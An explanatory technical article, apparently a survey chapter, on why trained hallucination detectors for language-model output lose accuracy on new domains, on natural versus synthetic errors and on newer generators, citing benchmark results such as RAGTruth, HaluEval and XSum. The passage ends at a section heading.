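# Why hallucination detectors fail on new domains, tasks and text generators

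## What a trained hallucination detector does and what counts as generalization

A hallucination is generated content that is false or that the source given to the language model does not support. A hallucination detector is a trained model that scores generated text, either as a whole or in parts. A high score means that the text probably contains a hallucination. Developers train detectors on texts in which people or other models have marked the hallucinations. The generator is the language model that wrote the text being scored.

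A detector generalizes if it stays accurate on texts unlike its training data, such as news summaries from a newer generator, or medical answers when it was trained on restaurant descriptions. Measuring this takes care because two datasets usually differ in several ways at once, including what their annotators counted as an error.

### Unsupported and untrue

Text is faithful if its source supports it, and factual if it is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of text that is factual but unfaithful. A BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's run for mayor of London never mentioned the year of the election, but a summarization model wrote "2016", which was correct. A summary can also be faithful but not factual, when it accurately repeats a mistake in its source.

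Researchers also sort unfaithful content by its relation to the source. Intrinsic errors contradict the source, while extrinsic errors add something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives an example of each, using summaries of an article about vaccines. According to the article, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, so the claim that the FDA rejected it that year is an intrinsic error. The claim that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is an extrinsic error, because the article contains nothing about such trials and readers can't use it to check whether the claim is true.

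Studies differ on whether to label true but unsourced claims as hallucinations. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, collected nearly 18,000 responses from six language models using retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system gives the model passages or records and tells it to write from them. If a model wrote that a restaurant takes credit cards and the record did not mention cards, the annotators marked a hallucination, even if the claim was true. Niu and colleagues reasoned that models often get such details wrong, and that a model in these applications is usually told to stick to its references. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had no source document. They used a language model with web search to check each name, date and citation, and labeled the ones it could not support as hallucinated.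 If the restaurant does take credit cards, a detector trained on the RAGTruth labels should still flag the claim, while one trained to check facts against the world should let it pass.

### Three families of detector

One question in RAGTruth is how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to a retrieved passage, good 3D pictures can be taken between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, and the best between weeks 24 and 30. A model recommended scheduling a 3D ultrasound "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The annotators marked that phrase as a conflict with the source. Nearly every word in it also occurs in the passage, so a detector that only looked for unfamiliar words would miss it.

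Entailment classifiers come from natural language inference, an older task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. To detect hallucinations, the classifier takes the passage as the first text and the answer as the second. If it gives a probability of 0.2 that the passage implies the answer, the hallucination score is 0.8, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags the answer. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a detector of this kind for checking language models' output. Its score is instead high for supported claims, with a default threshold of 0.5, and the detector combines "contradicts" and "does neither" into a single label, unsupported.

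Longer texts need a rule for combining scores, and the same classifier can pass a text under one rule and flag it under another. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) splits the document and the summary into sentences and runs the classifier on every pair of document and summary sentences. The simpler of its two methods takes the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence and averages these values. In the paper's worked example, a three-sentence summary gets 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. Nothing in the document supports the last sentence, yet the average is 0.67, which would pass a threshold of 0.5. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a stricter rule. For each claim, it subtracts the strongest contradiction from the strongest support. If the result is zero or less for even one claim, the whole response gets the maximum hallucination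 score.

Taggers score each token, a word or piece of a word. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) joins the retrieved passages, the question and the answer into one input for ModernBERT, a network that encodes text. It trains the network on RAGTruth to give each answer token a probability of being unsupported. Answer tokens inside a marked span have the label 1 and the others 0; the passages and the question inform the prediction but have no labels. In use, the system joins neighboring tokens that score above 0.5 into a span. For the ultrasound answer, a good tagger might give about 0.1 to "schedule the appointment" and 0.8 to every token from "between" to "pictures", and a user would see that phrase highlighted. The highlighted spans can also be reduced to a single flag by counting any response that has one as hallucinated. A single score for a whole response can't be converted into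 spans, because it doesn't show where the error is.

Probes use a language model's internal activations. As the model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, the hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, give the simplest form:

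p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state of one token at one layer, w is a list of learned weights, one for each number in h, and b is a learned constant. The logistic function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a hallucination. Training changes only w and b, not the language model. While a generator is writing "between 20 and 32 weeks", the probe produces a probability at each token, so it can flag a possible hallucination before the sentence is finished. For existing text, one runs the prompt and response through the model again to recover the hidden states.

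Other probes differ mainly in which hidden states they use and how they combine the results. Obeso and colleagues score a name or date by the highest probability their probe assigns to any of its tokens. The linear probe in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) scores a whole answer from the hidden state at a single position, which can come before the model starts answering. Each probe's learned weights fit one layer of one network. If a generator's activations are not public, researchers have to pass its text through a different, open model. In *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how researchers build and use hallucination benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov point out that this replaces the generator's signal with the other model's, and they ask researchers to report it.

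### Three ways to grade a detector

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a detector's flags that are right, and recall, the share of real errors that it flags. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either precision or recall is low. Precision depends on how common errors are in the test data, so F1 does too.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two accuracies, one on the hallucinated examples and one on the clean ones. A detector that flags everything or nothing scores 50%, whatever share of the examples are hallucinated. Laban and colleagues chose this metric because the share of consistent summaries in their six datasets ranged from 6.6% to 90.6%.

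AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, a detector can keep a high AUROC on new data while its old threshold produces mostly false alarms.

### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic errors

A benchmark is a set of labeled examples and a rule for scoring detectors on them. Belikova and Rykov divide benchmarks by how the errors got into the examples.

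RAGTruth is a natural benchmark, meaning that nobody decided in advance which errors should occur. Niu and colleagues gave the generators ordinary tasks with plain prompts, and annotators then looked for errors in the responses. Two people labeled each response, with a third review where they differed considerably.

In a semi-natural benchmark, the model makes the errors itself, but under conditions researchers set up to make errors likely. For the PsiloQA dataset, described in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages. Other models then answered the questions without seeing the passages, and GPT-4o marked where their answers departed from its own answer and the passage. Only about 14,000 of the roughly 70,000 samples contain no marked error. Because the models had to answer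 from memory, mistakes of recall are probably over-represented compared with mistakes in using a document. The paper calls this data natural because nobody inserted the errors. Belikova and Rykov's narrower definition of "natural" is more helpful for studying generalization, since withholding the passage affects which errors appear.

Synthetic benchmarks contain deliberate errors. To build *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". One example in their instructions is a question about the highway that leads to Zilpo Road in Kentucky, with U.S. Highway 60 as the right answer and U.S. Highway 70 as the hallucinated one. ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to each question and then picked the more plausible one. Another method is to edit the source instead of the text. CH-Wang and colleagues made a correct sentence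 about Elvis Presley's fame wrong by changing the source to describe him as one of the least well-known musicians of his century.

Synthetic construction lets researchers choose the types and number of errors. However, the errors reflect the method used to produce them, and detectors trained on such data often lose accuracy on natural errors. A dataset's name does not always show which kind of error a study used. HaluEval, for example, also includes 5,000 real ChatGPT responses with human labels. Li and colleagues kept the queries whose three sampled responses were least similar, since disagreement is a sign of hallucination. This selection makes that part of the dataset semi-natural by Belikova and Rykov's criterion.

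### A score for a detector and a benchmark together

Belikova and Rykov write the score of a detector d on a benchmark B as

S(d;B) = 𝔼[ μ(ℓ̂, ℓ) ], with ℓ̂ = Π(d(x, y, E))

The input is x, the generated text is y, and E is the evidence available for checking it: a source document, retrieved passages, or facts about the world at some date. The detector turns these into its raw output, d(x, y, E). The symbol Π stands for whatever converts that output into the form the benchmark requires, such as applying a threshold, averaging over sentences or merging tokens into spans. The result is the prediction ℓ̂. The metric μ compares it with the annotators' label ℓ, and 𝔼 is the average over the benchmark's examples. (F1 and AUROC use the whole test set at once and are not averages over single examples, so for them the formula is a schema.)

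In the ultrasound case, x is the question, y the answer and E the retrieved passages. A tagger's raw output is a list of token probabilities, and Π merges the tokens above 0.5 into a predicted phrase. ℓ is the phrase the annotators marked, and μ could be the character overlap between the two phrases.

The letter B covers six choices: the distribution of examples, the source of the errors, the unit of annotation, the set of possible labels, the rule for assigning them, and the metric. Changing any of these can change a detector's score even when the detector stays the same. Belikova and Rykov illustrate this with one prediction that scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the annotations mark characters, words, entities or sentences. They consider scores from two benchmarks directly comparable only if these choices are sufficiently compatible.

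We can use this notation to define generalization. Suppose a developer trains d on data from benchmark A. Its score on held-out examples from A, S(d;A), is the in-distribution score, and its score on another benchmark, S(d;B), is an out-of-distribution score. The drop, S(d;A) − S(d;B), is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because B may be harder or have noisier labels. It is better to compare two detectors on the same benchmark. If d′ is the same kind of detector trained on data from B, then S(d′;B) − S(d;B) is how much lower the score on B is when the detector is trained on A instead of B. Computing this difference requires labeled training data from B, which someone moving to a new domain often doesn't have.

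### What changes between datasets, and what could repair it

Statisticians describe a classifier's data by the joint distribution of its inputs X and labels Y. Any change in that distribution is a distribution shift. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) reviews the main types, which roughly match three changes that matter for hallucination detectors: changes in the texts and errors, in the base rate, and in the labeling rule.

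A new generator, task or subject brings new sentences and new kinds of mistake. If annotators would still give any given text the same label as before, this is a covariate shift, in which the distribution of X changes but the probability of Y given X does not. An ideal classifier would be unaffected, but a real one has learned how Y depends on X only from its training examples and can be wrong on texts unlike them. The usual fix is to retrain it, either on examples from the new setting or on the old examples with more weight on those that resemble the new ones. Changing the threshold helps if all the scores have shifted up or down together. It cannot change the order of the scores, so if a hallucinated text scores lower than a clean one, no threshold will flag the first and pass the second.

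Base rates vary widely even within one dataset. In RAGTruth, 29.1% of the answers to questions contain a hallucination, compared with 68.6% of the business descriptions written from structured data. Rates also vary by generator. On the question-answering part, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports rates from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, a small open model. If only the rate differs, and hallucinated and clean texts each look the same as before, the detector's probability can be corrected with Bayes' theorem. One converts the probability to odds and multiplies them by the new odds of a hallucination divided by the old odds. This keeps the examples in the same order, so it has the same effect on the flags as a new threshold and requires no retraining. The correction needs an estimate of the new rate, and scores that behaved like true probabilities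 on the old data. It also assumes that only the rate differs, which is doubtful in practice because GPT-4's errors probably differ from Llama-2-7B's in kind as well as in number.

The labeling rule can change while the texts stay the same. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, merged nine datasets of summaries and found 100 cases in which the same summary had different labels in two datasets. Some such disagreements are ordinary human error, but others result from different rules. For one dataset in their benchmark, Laban and colleagues counted a summary as consistent only if every annotator had given it five points out of five; for another, a majority of annotators was enough. Rules for marking spans differ too. CH-Wang and colleagues asked for the smallest span that would have to change for the response to agree with its source. In the ultrasound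 answer, that could be just the two numbers, whereas the RAGTruth annotators marked the whole phrase.

Heiser and colleagues would call this a change in the probability of Y given X, a kind of shift they describe as generally hard to adapt to. A new threshold can make a detector stricter or more lenient overall, but it cannot make the detector accept true unsourced claims and still reject false ones. Retraining works if the new labels follow the new rule, but more data labeled under the old rule only reinforces the old rule. Sometimes the easiest fix is to change the labels. Niu and colleagues separately marked spans that the source does not mention but that may be true, so a user who cares only about truth can treat those spans differently without annotating the texts again. Tang and colleagues revised a dataset called Polytope in a similar way. Laban and colleagues had counted omissions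 from a summary as inconsistencies, but Tang and colleagues decided that omissions are not factual errors. This changed the dataset's base rate, although the summaries were the same.

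## From artificial errors to the errors models make

Natural errors take a lot of work to collect. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, examined one set of machine-written news summaries in which only 14% contained an error. At that rate, annotators have to read about 7,000 summaries to find 1,000 with a mistake. Checking for errors is also difficult. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, gave 18 annotators two rounds of training in checking answers against source documents, some of them very long. A single annotator was still right only about 77% of the time, so they collected up to six labels for each example. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, note that natural errors appear unpredictably and vary between models, which makes it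 hard to plan how many of each kind a dataset will contain.

A program that inserts errors can record which words it changed, so it can produce tens of thousands of labeled examples with almost none of this work.

### Swap, negate, add noise

Kryscinski and colleagues set out an influential early recipe in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) and used it to train a detector called FactCC. The recipe starts from a correct sentence and applies one of a few rules. Goyal and Durrett illustrate them with a summary about Apple misleading customers over "its new iPad 3.0 version":

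- An entity swap replaces "iPad" with "iPhone".
- A number swap replaces "3.0" with "10".
- A pronoun swap replaces "its" with "her". The new pronoun has to come from the same grammatical group, so that the sentence stays well formed.
- Negation turns "has been accused" into "has not been accused".

These sentences get the label "inconsistent". The consistent examples include paraphrases, which the program makes by translating a sentence into another language and back. Finally, the program adds noise to both kinds of example by randomly deleting or repeating words, as in "Apple has has been accused", because generated text contains such slips and the detector should learn to ignore them.

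The recipe largely determines what kind of error the detector is trained on. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) explains that the replacement entity or number comes from the source document. The error in a swapped sentence is therefore intrinsic, meaning that it misuses something in the source. None of the rules adds an invented event or a plausible detail from outside the document. The survey also notes that FactCC fails on highly abstractive summaries, which reword and combine parts of the source instead of copying from it.

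Researchers still use rules like these. In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) built a detector for translations from Sinhala to English, a language pair with no labeled hallucinations. They swapped entities, changed numbers, replaced words with their antonyms and exchanged subjects with objects, and they also had a translation model rewrite some of the English sentences at random. The detector reached an F1 of 0.841 on held-out synthetic errors, but a version trained without the Sinhala sentences still reached 0.622. Nobody can check a translation without the original, so this version must have relied on traces that the corruption left in the English. The full detector does use the source, because it flagged every correct translation that the researchers paired with the wrong Sinhala sentence. They had no labeled natural errors to test it on.

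### Which errors summarizers make

Goyal and Durrett asked whether inserted errors resemble the errors models make. They sorted errors into four categories and divided the first three into intrinsic and extrinsic. Their example is an article about a court case in which Apple's lawyer, Paul Anastassiou, said that Apple had never claimed the iPad would work fully on Telstra's 4G network.

- Entity-related errors involve names, quantities or dates. "Paul Telstra" is intrinsic because it joins two names from the article, whereas a name from outside the article would be extrinsic.
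- Event-related errors misstate what happened or who did it. A summary in which the lawyer, instead of Apple, "never claimed" something is intrinsic. One in which he "held a press conference" is extrinsic.
- Noun phrase errors attach a wrong or invented description to a noun.
- Other errors include ungrammatical and repetitive text.

The two authors classified the errors themselves. On 50 summaries that both read, they agreed 74% of the time on which words were wrong, and 84% of the time on the category when they had marked the same words. The shares below are therefore approximate.

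They compared two datasets. In one, XSum, the first sentence of each BBC article serves as its summary. That sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article lacks, and Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in about 75% of these reference summaries. A summarizer trained on them learns to add information. In 100 XSum summaries by BART, a leading summarizer at the time, 60% of the errors were extrinsic, meaning that they added information that wasn't in the article.

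The human-written summaries in CNN/DailyMail stay closer to the article's wording. Most model errors on this dataset were intrinsic and event-related, and arose when a model shortened or merged sentences. One model's summary said two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in a hospital after a trip there.

The synthetic errors did not match those in either dataset. The rules produced few event-related errors, and almost all of those came from pronoun swaps. Training on swaps such as "her" for "its" gives a detector few examples of sentences that wrongly merge unrelated subjects, such as a hospital and a holiday.

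### Detectors that pass the synthetic test and fail the real one

Goyal and Durrett then trained detectors on two kinds of synthetic data. The first followed the method of Kryscinski and colleagues, with about 50,000 examples for each of the two news sources. For the second, they had a model paraphrase correct summaries and took its tenth-best attempt, assuming that any new information in it was probably wrong. This gave 40,000 examples for each source, with errors made by the model itself.

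One detector judged the summary as a whole. The other two judged each grammatical link between a pair of words and flagged the summary if the source did not support every link. In a summary sentence about arrests at some games, the source may support the link between "seven" and "games" but not the one between "arrested" and "games". The first of these two was trained with a label on every link, and the second with only a label on the whole summary. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 50.

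| Training errors | Detector | CNN/DailyMail, synthetic | CNN/DailyMail, natural | XSum, synthetic | XSum, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps and other rules | Whole summary | 96.4 | 72.3 | 96.1 | 50.9 |
| Swaps and other rules | Links, link labels | 95.4 | 76.7 | 94.3 | 51.2 |
| Swaps and other rules | Links, summary labels | 94.8 | 75.2 | 95.3 | 53.6 |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | Whole summary | 91.2 | 64.4 | 97.9 | 54.2 |
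| Tenth-best paraphrases | Links, link labels | 97.3 | 72.1 | 97.1 | 53.0 |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | Links, summary labels | 97.8 | 71.1 | 95.9 | 51.6 |

Every detector scored above 90% on held-out errors of the kind it had trained on. Scores on natural errors fell to between 64% and 77% for CNN/DailyMail and almost to chance for XSum.

To test whether XSum is simply harder, Goyal and Durrett trained the same detectors on 2,000 XSum summaries with human labels. The detector with link labels scored 78.7%, compared with 51.2% after training on about 50,000 synthetic examples. This gain of 27.5 points is S(d′;B) − S(d;B) in the notation of the previous section. The drop from the synthetic test to the natural one was 43.1 points, so about 16 points remain even with natural training data. Those 16 points could come from harder errors, noisier labels or the much smaller training set. The detector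 that judged whole summaries gained less from the human labels and reached 65.6%.

Goyal and Durrett attribute the failure on XSum to the difference between artificial errors and those models make. Wrong labels on the supposedly clean examples probably also contributed. The method for generating synthetic data treats reference summaries as correct, but most of those in XSum are not. The training data therefore contains thousands of invented details labeled "consistent", so the detector learns to accept the kind of error that BART makes most often.

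Training on natural errors did not help on a dataset with different errors. Goyal and Durrett took the detectors trained on human-labeled XSum summaries and tested them on CNN/DailyMail, where the best one scored 55.9%. A detector trained on synthetic swaps, which were more like the errors in CNN/DailyMail, scored 76.7%.

A developer who has only synthetic data may also struggle to decide when to stop training. During training, accuracy on held-out synthetic errors in CNN/DailyMail rose steadily, while accuracy on human-labeled summaries fluctuated. Goyal and Durrett chose the version of each CNN/DailyMail detector that did best on a human-labeled validation set. Without such a set, a developer could easily pick a worse version.

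### How the mix of errors changes recall

A detector's recall can fall even if it handles each type of error exactly as well as before. If a share m of the errors is intrinsic, then

overall recall = m × (recall on intrinsic errors) + (1 − m) × (recall on extrinsic errors)

A hypothetical detector finds 95% of intrinsic errors and 40% of extrinsic ones. If 90% of the errors in its synthetic test set are intrinsic, as they might be if most came from swaps, its recall there is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895. Goyal and Durrett found that 40% of BART's errors on XSum were intrinsic and 60% extrinsic. On summaries with that mix, and with the same detection rates, the detector's recall falls to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.62.

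The same arithmetic suggests that the mix of error types can't fully explain the detectors' poor results on XSum. If the invented detector also passes 95% of clean summaries, the change in mix lowers its balanced accuracy from about 92% to about 79%. Even if it found no extrinsic errors at all, its recall would be 0.38 and its balanced accuracy 66.5%, still well above the 51% to 54% that Goyal and Durrett measured. Their detectors must also have missed many intrinsic errors, flagged many clean summaries, or both. Natural and synthetic errors seem to differ within each type as well as in their proportions.

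Real detectors can be much better at catching one type of error than the other. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, tested HHEM, an open entailment classifier, on summaries of customer-service conversations at the travel company Expedia. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct sentences in two ways. For an intrinsic error, it changed a fact, such as a booking charge of 1,078.84 Canadian dollars to 899.50. For an extrinsic error, it kept the charge and added that this was roughly the cost of a new iPhone 14. On a scale from 1 (highly unfaithful) to 5 (fully faithful), HHEM gave correct summaries an average of 4.25. The average fell to 1.55 when every sentence contained an intrinsic error, but only to 3.27 when every sentence contained an extrinsic one. That is about 0.57 on HHEM's original scale from 0 to 1, so a threshold of 0.5 would pass a typical summary with an invented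 detail in every sentence.

Additional training on synthetic extrinsic errors closed the gap. The average score for summaries full of extrinsic errors fell to 1.08, while correct summaries still scored 4.16. The training examples were descriptions of holiday properties, so the improvement carried over to another type of text. However, all the errors in this test were synthetic, and GPT-4o wrote them from similar instructions. This is good evidence that HHEM had a blind spot and that training can remove it, but not that the retrained detector finds natural extrinsic errors.

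Unlike HHEM, the probes in CH-Wang and colleagues' study detected extrinsic errors more easily than intrinsic ones at every layer of the language model.

### Probes trained on one kind and tested on the other

CH-Wang and colleagues trained separate probes on natural and synthetic errors and tested each probe on both kinds. The three tasks were summarizing news, replying in a conversation using a given fact, and describing restaurants from a list of attributes (data-to-text). The natural errors came from Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta. For the news task, the synthetic errors came from BUMP, an existing dataset of human-written summaries that people had edited to contradict or go beyond the article. For the other two tasks, they mostly changed the source instead of the text, as in the Elvis Presley example. In the restaurant data, they removed some attributes or replaced them with random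 ones.

The scores are F1 for whole responses. The last column gives the F1 of random guessing on natural data, with the rate of guessing "hallucination" chosen to maximize F1.

| Task | Natural to natural | Synthetic to natural | Natural to synthetic | Synthetic to synthetic | Tuned guess on natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
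| Data-to-text | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The probe trained on synthetic restaurant descriptions had an F1 of 0.99 on other synthetic descriptions but only 0.71 on natural errors, the same as guessing. Guessing scores this high because 54% of the responses in this dataset contain an error, so flagging every response gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.70. In the conversation task, where 70% of the responses contain an error, the probe's F1 of 0.83 is only slightly better than guessing. On the natural errors, the probe's flags were no more useful than random ones at the threshold used. The probe may still have learned something, since its scores could rank responses better than chance if that threshold was badly placed.

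A much simpler method did about as well as the probes trained on synthetic errors. It flags a response if the generator gave the words a low average probability, and it needs labeled data only to set the threshold. It scored 0.64, 0.81 and 0.72 on the three tasks, compared with 0.66, 0.83 and 0.71 for the probes.

In two of the tasks, probes trained on natural errors detected both natural and synthetic errors well. The restaurant probe trained on natural errors scored 0.94 on synthetic errors, higher than on natural ones. This may be because changing a random attribute produces fairly blatant mistakes, which a probe that can find subtler ones also catches.

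News summaries are the exception: the probe trained on natural errors scored 0.17 on the synthetic ones, whereas flagging everything would have scored 0.67. Unless its flags were worse than random, the probe must have missed about nine in ten of the edited summaries. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that BUMP's annotation instructions may have differed too much from their own, in which case part of the failure comes from the difference in labeling rules.

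CH-Wang and colleagues point out another confound in the news comparison. BUMP provided fewer training examples than the natural data (1,778 labeled summaries in total, compared with 4,684), which put the synthetic probe at a disadvantage. The researchers matched training set sizes for the other two tasks, so sample size can't explain the result for restaurants, which is the clearest failure of the three.

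In all three tasks, the natural and synthetic responses also differ in who wrote them. Llama-2-13B wrote the natural responses, but people wrote most of the synthetic ones, and the researchers ran that text through the model to obtain its activations. A probe trained on synthetic data therefore learns mostly from the model's representations of text people wrote, but is tested on representations of text the model wrote. The experiment can't separate the effect of unrealistic errors from the effect of this change in authorship.

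### High scores on HaluEval

Synthetic errors can also mislead researchers who use them only for testing. Chen and colleagues ran the same detection methods on four question-answering benchmarks. For one of these, HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote wrong answers on request. For the other three, people labeled the errors in answers that models gave to ordinary questions. Those three were the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a small dataset called Dolly, and TRIVIA+, which Chen and colleagues built.

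Every method had an F1 of at least 0.82 on HaluEval, but none exceeded 0.70 on the other three benchmarks. A language model given instructions for judging answers, but no training, scored 0.83 on HaluEval, 0.62 on RAGTruth, 0.65 on Dolly and 0.69 on TRIVIA+.

The largest difference was for a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, which scored 0.996 on HaluEval, 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. Chen and colleagues trained a separate version on each benchmark's own training examples, so its low scores on natural errors are in-distribution, unlike those in the experiments above. They show that natural errors are harder to detect even when the detector is trained on natural errors, and that a near-perfect score on HaluEval gives little indication of how a detector will do elsewhere.

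Chen and colleagues also plotted the examples in two dimensions, using numerical representations from an entailment classifier. HaluEval's hallucinated answers mostly formed groups separate from the correct ones. In RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, the two kinds of answer overlapped. A detector can do well on HaluEval by learning to separate the groups, whatever the difference between them is.

Some of the gap has other causes. Half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with 35% in TRIVIA+, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.67 on HaluEval and 0.52 on TRIVIA+. The documents in TRIVIA+ are also much longer. But there is a similar gap in accuracy. The fine-tuned model was right on 99.6% of HaluEval examples and 72.7% of TRIVIA+ examples. Labeling every TRIVIA+ answer clean would be right about 65% of the time.

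The errors in TRIVIA+ are also less natural than Chen and colleagues' term "organic" suggests. To save annotators' time, they kept only questions on which one model's answer shared very little wording with the correct answer. This selection makes the dataset semi-natural in Belikova and Rykov's terms. It may leave out subtle errors that change one word of a correct answer, although the detectors did about equally well on answers with more and less overlap.

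### What synthetic errors are good for

Qiu and colleagues still chose synthetic errors for HaluCheck, a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of correct and hallucinated examples in English and Chinese. It covers both text and records of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. They chose synthetic errors partly because they could ask for obvious, moderate or subtle errors of each type and compare how well detectors did on them, which is difficult with whatever errors a generator happens to produce. They also knew which words had changed, so a detector can be graded on finding the exact error and correcting it. Synthetic errors also reduce leakage, where a public benchmark ends up in the training data of the models it is meant to test, because researchers can keep producing new examples automatically.

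The labels can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that a model told to write an error sometimes fails to, and that text assumed to be correct can contain natural errors. When Qiu and colleagues checked samples of HaluCheck by hand, about 98% of the changes to text were valid, compared with 92% for English agent records and 84% for Chinese ones. All three rates are higher than the 77% accuracy of Chen and colleagues' individual annotators, though the tasks were different.

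The best-supported use of synthetic errors is to rank detectors. Qiu and colleagues tested 14 language models on HaluCheck and on separate sets of natural errors. For text, the models' accuracy on the two was strongly correlated, at 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese. For agents, the correlation in accuracy was only 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with 14 models, although the correlation in F1 was 0.69. A synthetic benchmark can therefore identify the better of two models on text, even if it exaggerates how good both are. However, these models had no special training on HaluCheck's errors, and a detector trained on them could rise in the ranking without getting better at finding natural errors.

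In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) had already reached a similar conclusion about automatic metrics for summaries. They inserted one, two or three errors into correct summaries and checked whether each metric's score fell as the errors increased. The test exposed some poor metrics, such as ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Its score rose slightly as they added errors that did not involve names or other entities. ROUGE-L also did poorly on model-written XSum summaries, where its correlation with the amount of error that people found was +0.07, although a good metric should have a negative correlation. BERTScore, which compares words by their numerical representations, passed the inserted-error test and also had the best correlation on the model-written XSum summaries.

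That best correlation was only −0.17, however, and many of the correlations with inserted errors were close to −1. The inserted-error correlations compare averages at just three levels of error, so they are weak evidence of how well a metric judges a single summary. The ranking also had exceptions. The score from FEQA, a metric that turns a summary into questions and looks for the answers in the source, fell from 23.2 to 15.8 as inserted entity errors increased from one to three, but its correlation on real XSum summaries was +0.04. Gabriel and colleagues concluded that researchers still need human-labeled data to check the results.

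The evidence on training is less favorable. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on HaluCheck examples, and both improved on held-out examples from the same benchmark. On outside tests, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records. The wrong answers in the English test were also synthetic, written by a language model on request, so training on one kind of artificial error had made the models worse at recognizing another.

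*HalluPeer* (2026) reports a more successful transfer, from synthetic to natural errors in peer reviews of scientific papers. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, only on reviews with inserted errors. They then tested it on 1,161 real reviews from a different conference, in which annotators had identified 20 hallucinations. The detector found all 20, many more than models without the training. But it also flagged roughly 250 clean reviews (22.1%), so only about one flag in fourteen was correct. The 20 errors are also too few to show that it misses almost nothing, since a detector that catches 90% of such errors would find all 20 about one time in eight. It could still be useful for choosing which reviews a person should check.

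## From older text generators to newer ones

Natural errors can also become poor training data as generators improve. A detector trained on one generator's mistakes may later have to check text from a newer generator, which usually makes fewer and subtler mistakes. The newer generator also writes correct text differently, so the detector can both miss more errors and raise more false alarms.

### What changes with the generator

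Chan, Zeng and Ji (2023), in *Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization*, trained a detector to name the type of error in a news summary. They give an example of a mistake it caught and one it missed. In the first, an older summarizer wrote that "a school in northern ireland" had launched a program to help children with mental health problems. According to the article, a charity developed the program. The detector flagged the error.

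Chan and colleagues' detector found no error in a newer summarizer's statement that West Sussex's police and crime commissioner wanted to look at taking over East Sussex's fire service. She is the commissioner for Sussex, so only the word "West" is wrong, and that word also appears in the article, in the name of a county council. To find the mistake, a detector has to work out that "she" in the article refers to the Sussex commissioner, whom the article names earlier.

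Newer generators also write correct text differently. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared summaries by OpenAI's GPT-3 with those of summarizers fine-tuned on news datasets. Readers chose GPT-3's summary as the best for 58% of CNN articles, compared with 36% for BRIO, the strongest fine-tuned system. But four of the five automatic factuality metrics scored GPT-3 below BRIO on CNN articles. One of the four was DAE, Goyal and Durrett's detector, which checks grammatical links between words. It gave BRIO's summaries an average probability of 0.76 of being factual and GPT-3's 0.67, although the researchers rarely found a factual error in GPT-3's summaries.

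Goyal and colleagues noticed that systems that reworded the article more tended to score lower. They also point out that DAE and FactCC are trained to treat the reference summaries in standard datasets as correct, so the detectors learn to favor the style of those summaries. The researchers reported average scores and did not label every summary, so their results suggest that false alarms increased but don't show by how much.

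Together, these changes can make a detector give errors lower hallucination scores than correct sentences. Suppose a detector gives scores of about 0.9 to an older generator's errors and about 0.1 to its correct sentences. With a newer generator, the "West Sussex" sentence might score 0.3, because nearly all its words come from the article, while a correct but heavily reworded sentence scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 then misses the error and flags the correct sentence, and any threshold low enough to catch the error would also flag the correct sentence.

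### Summarizers sorted by age

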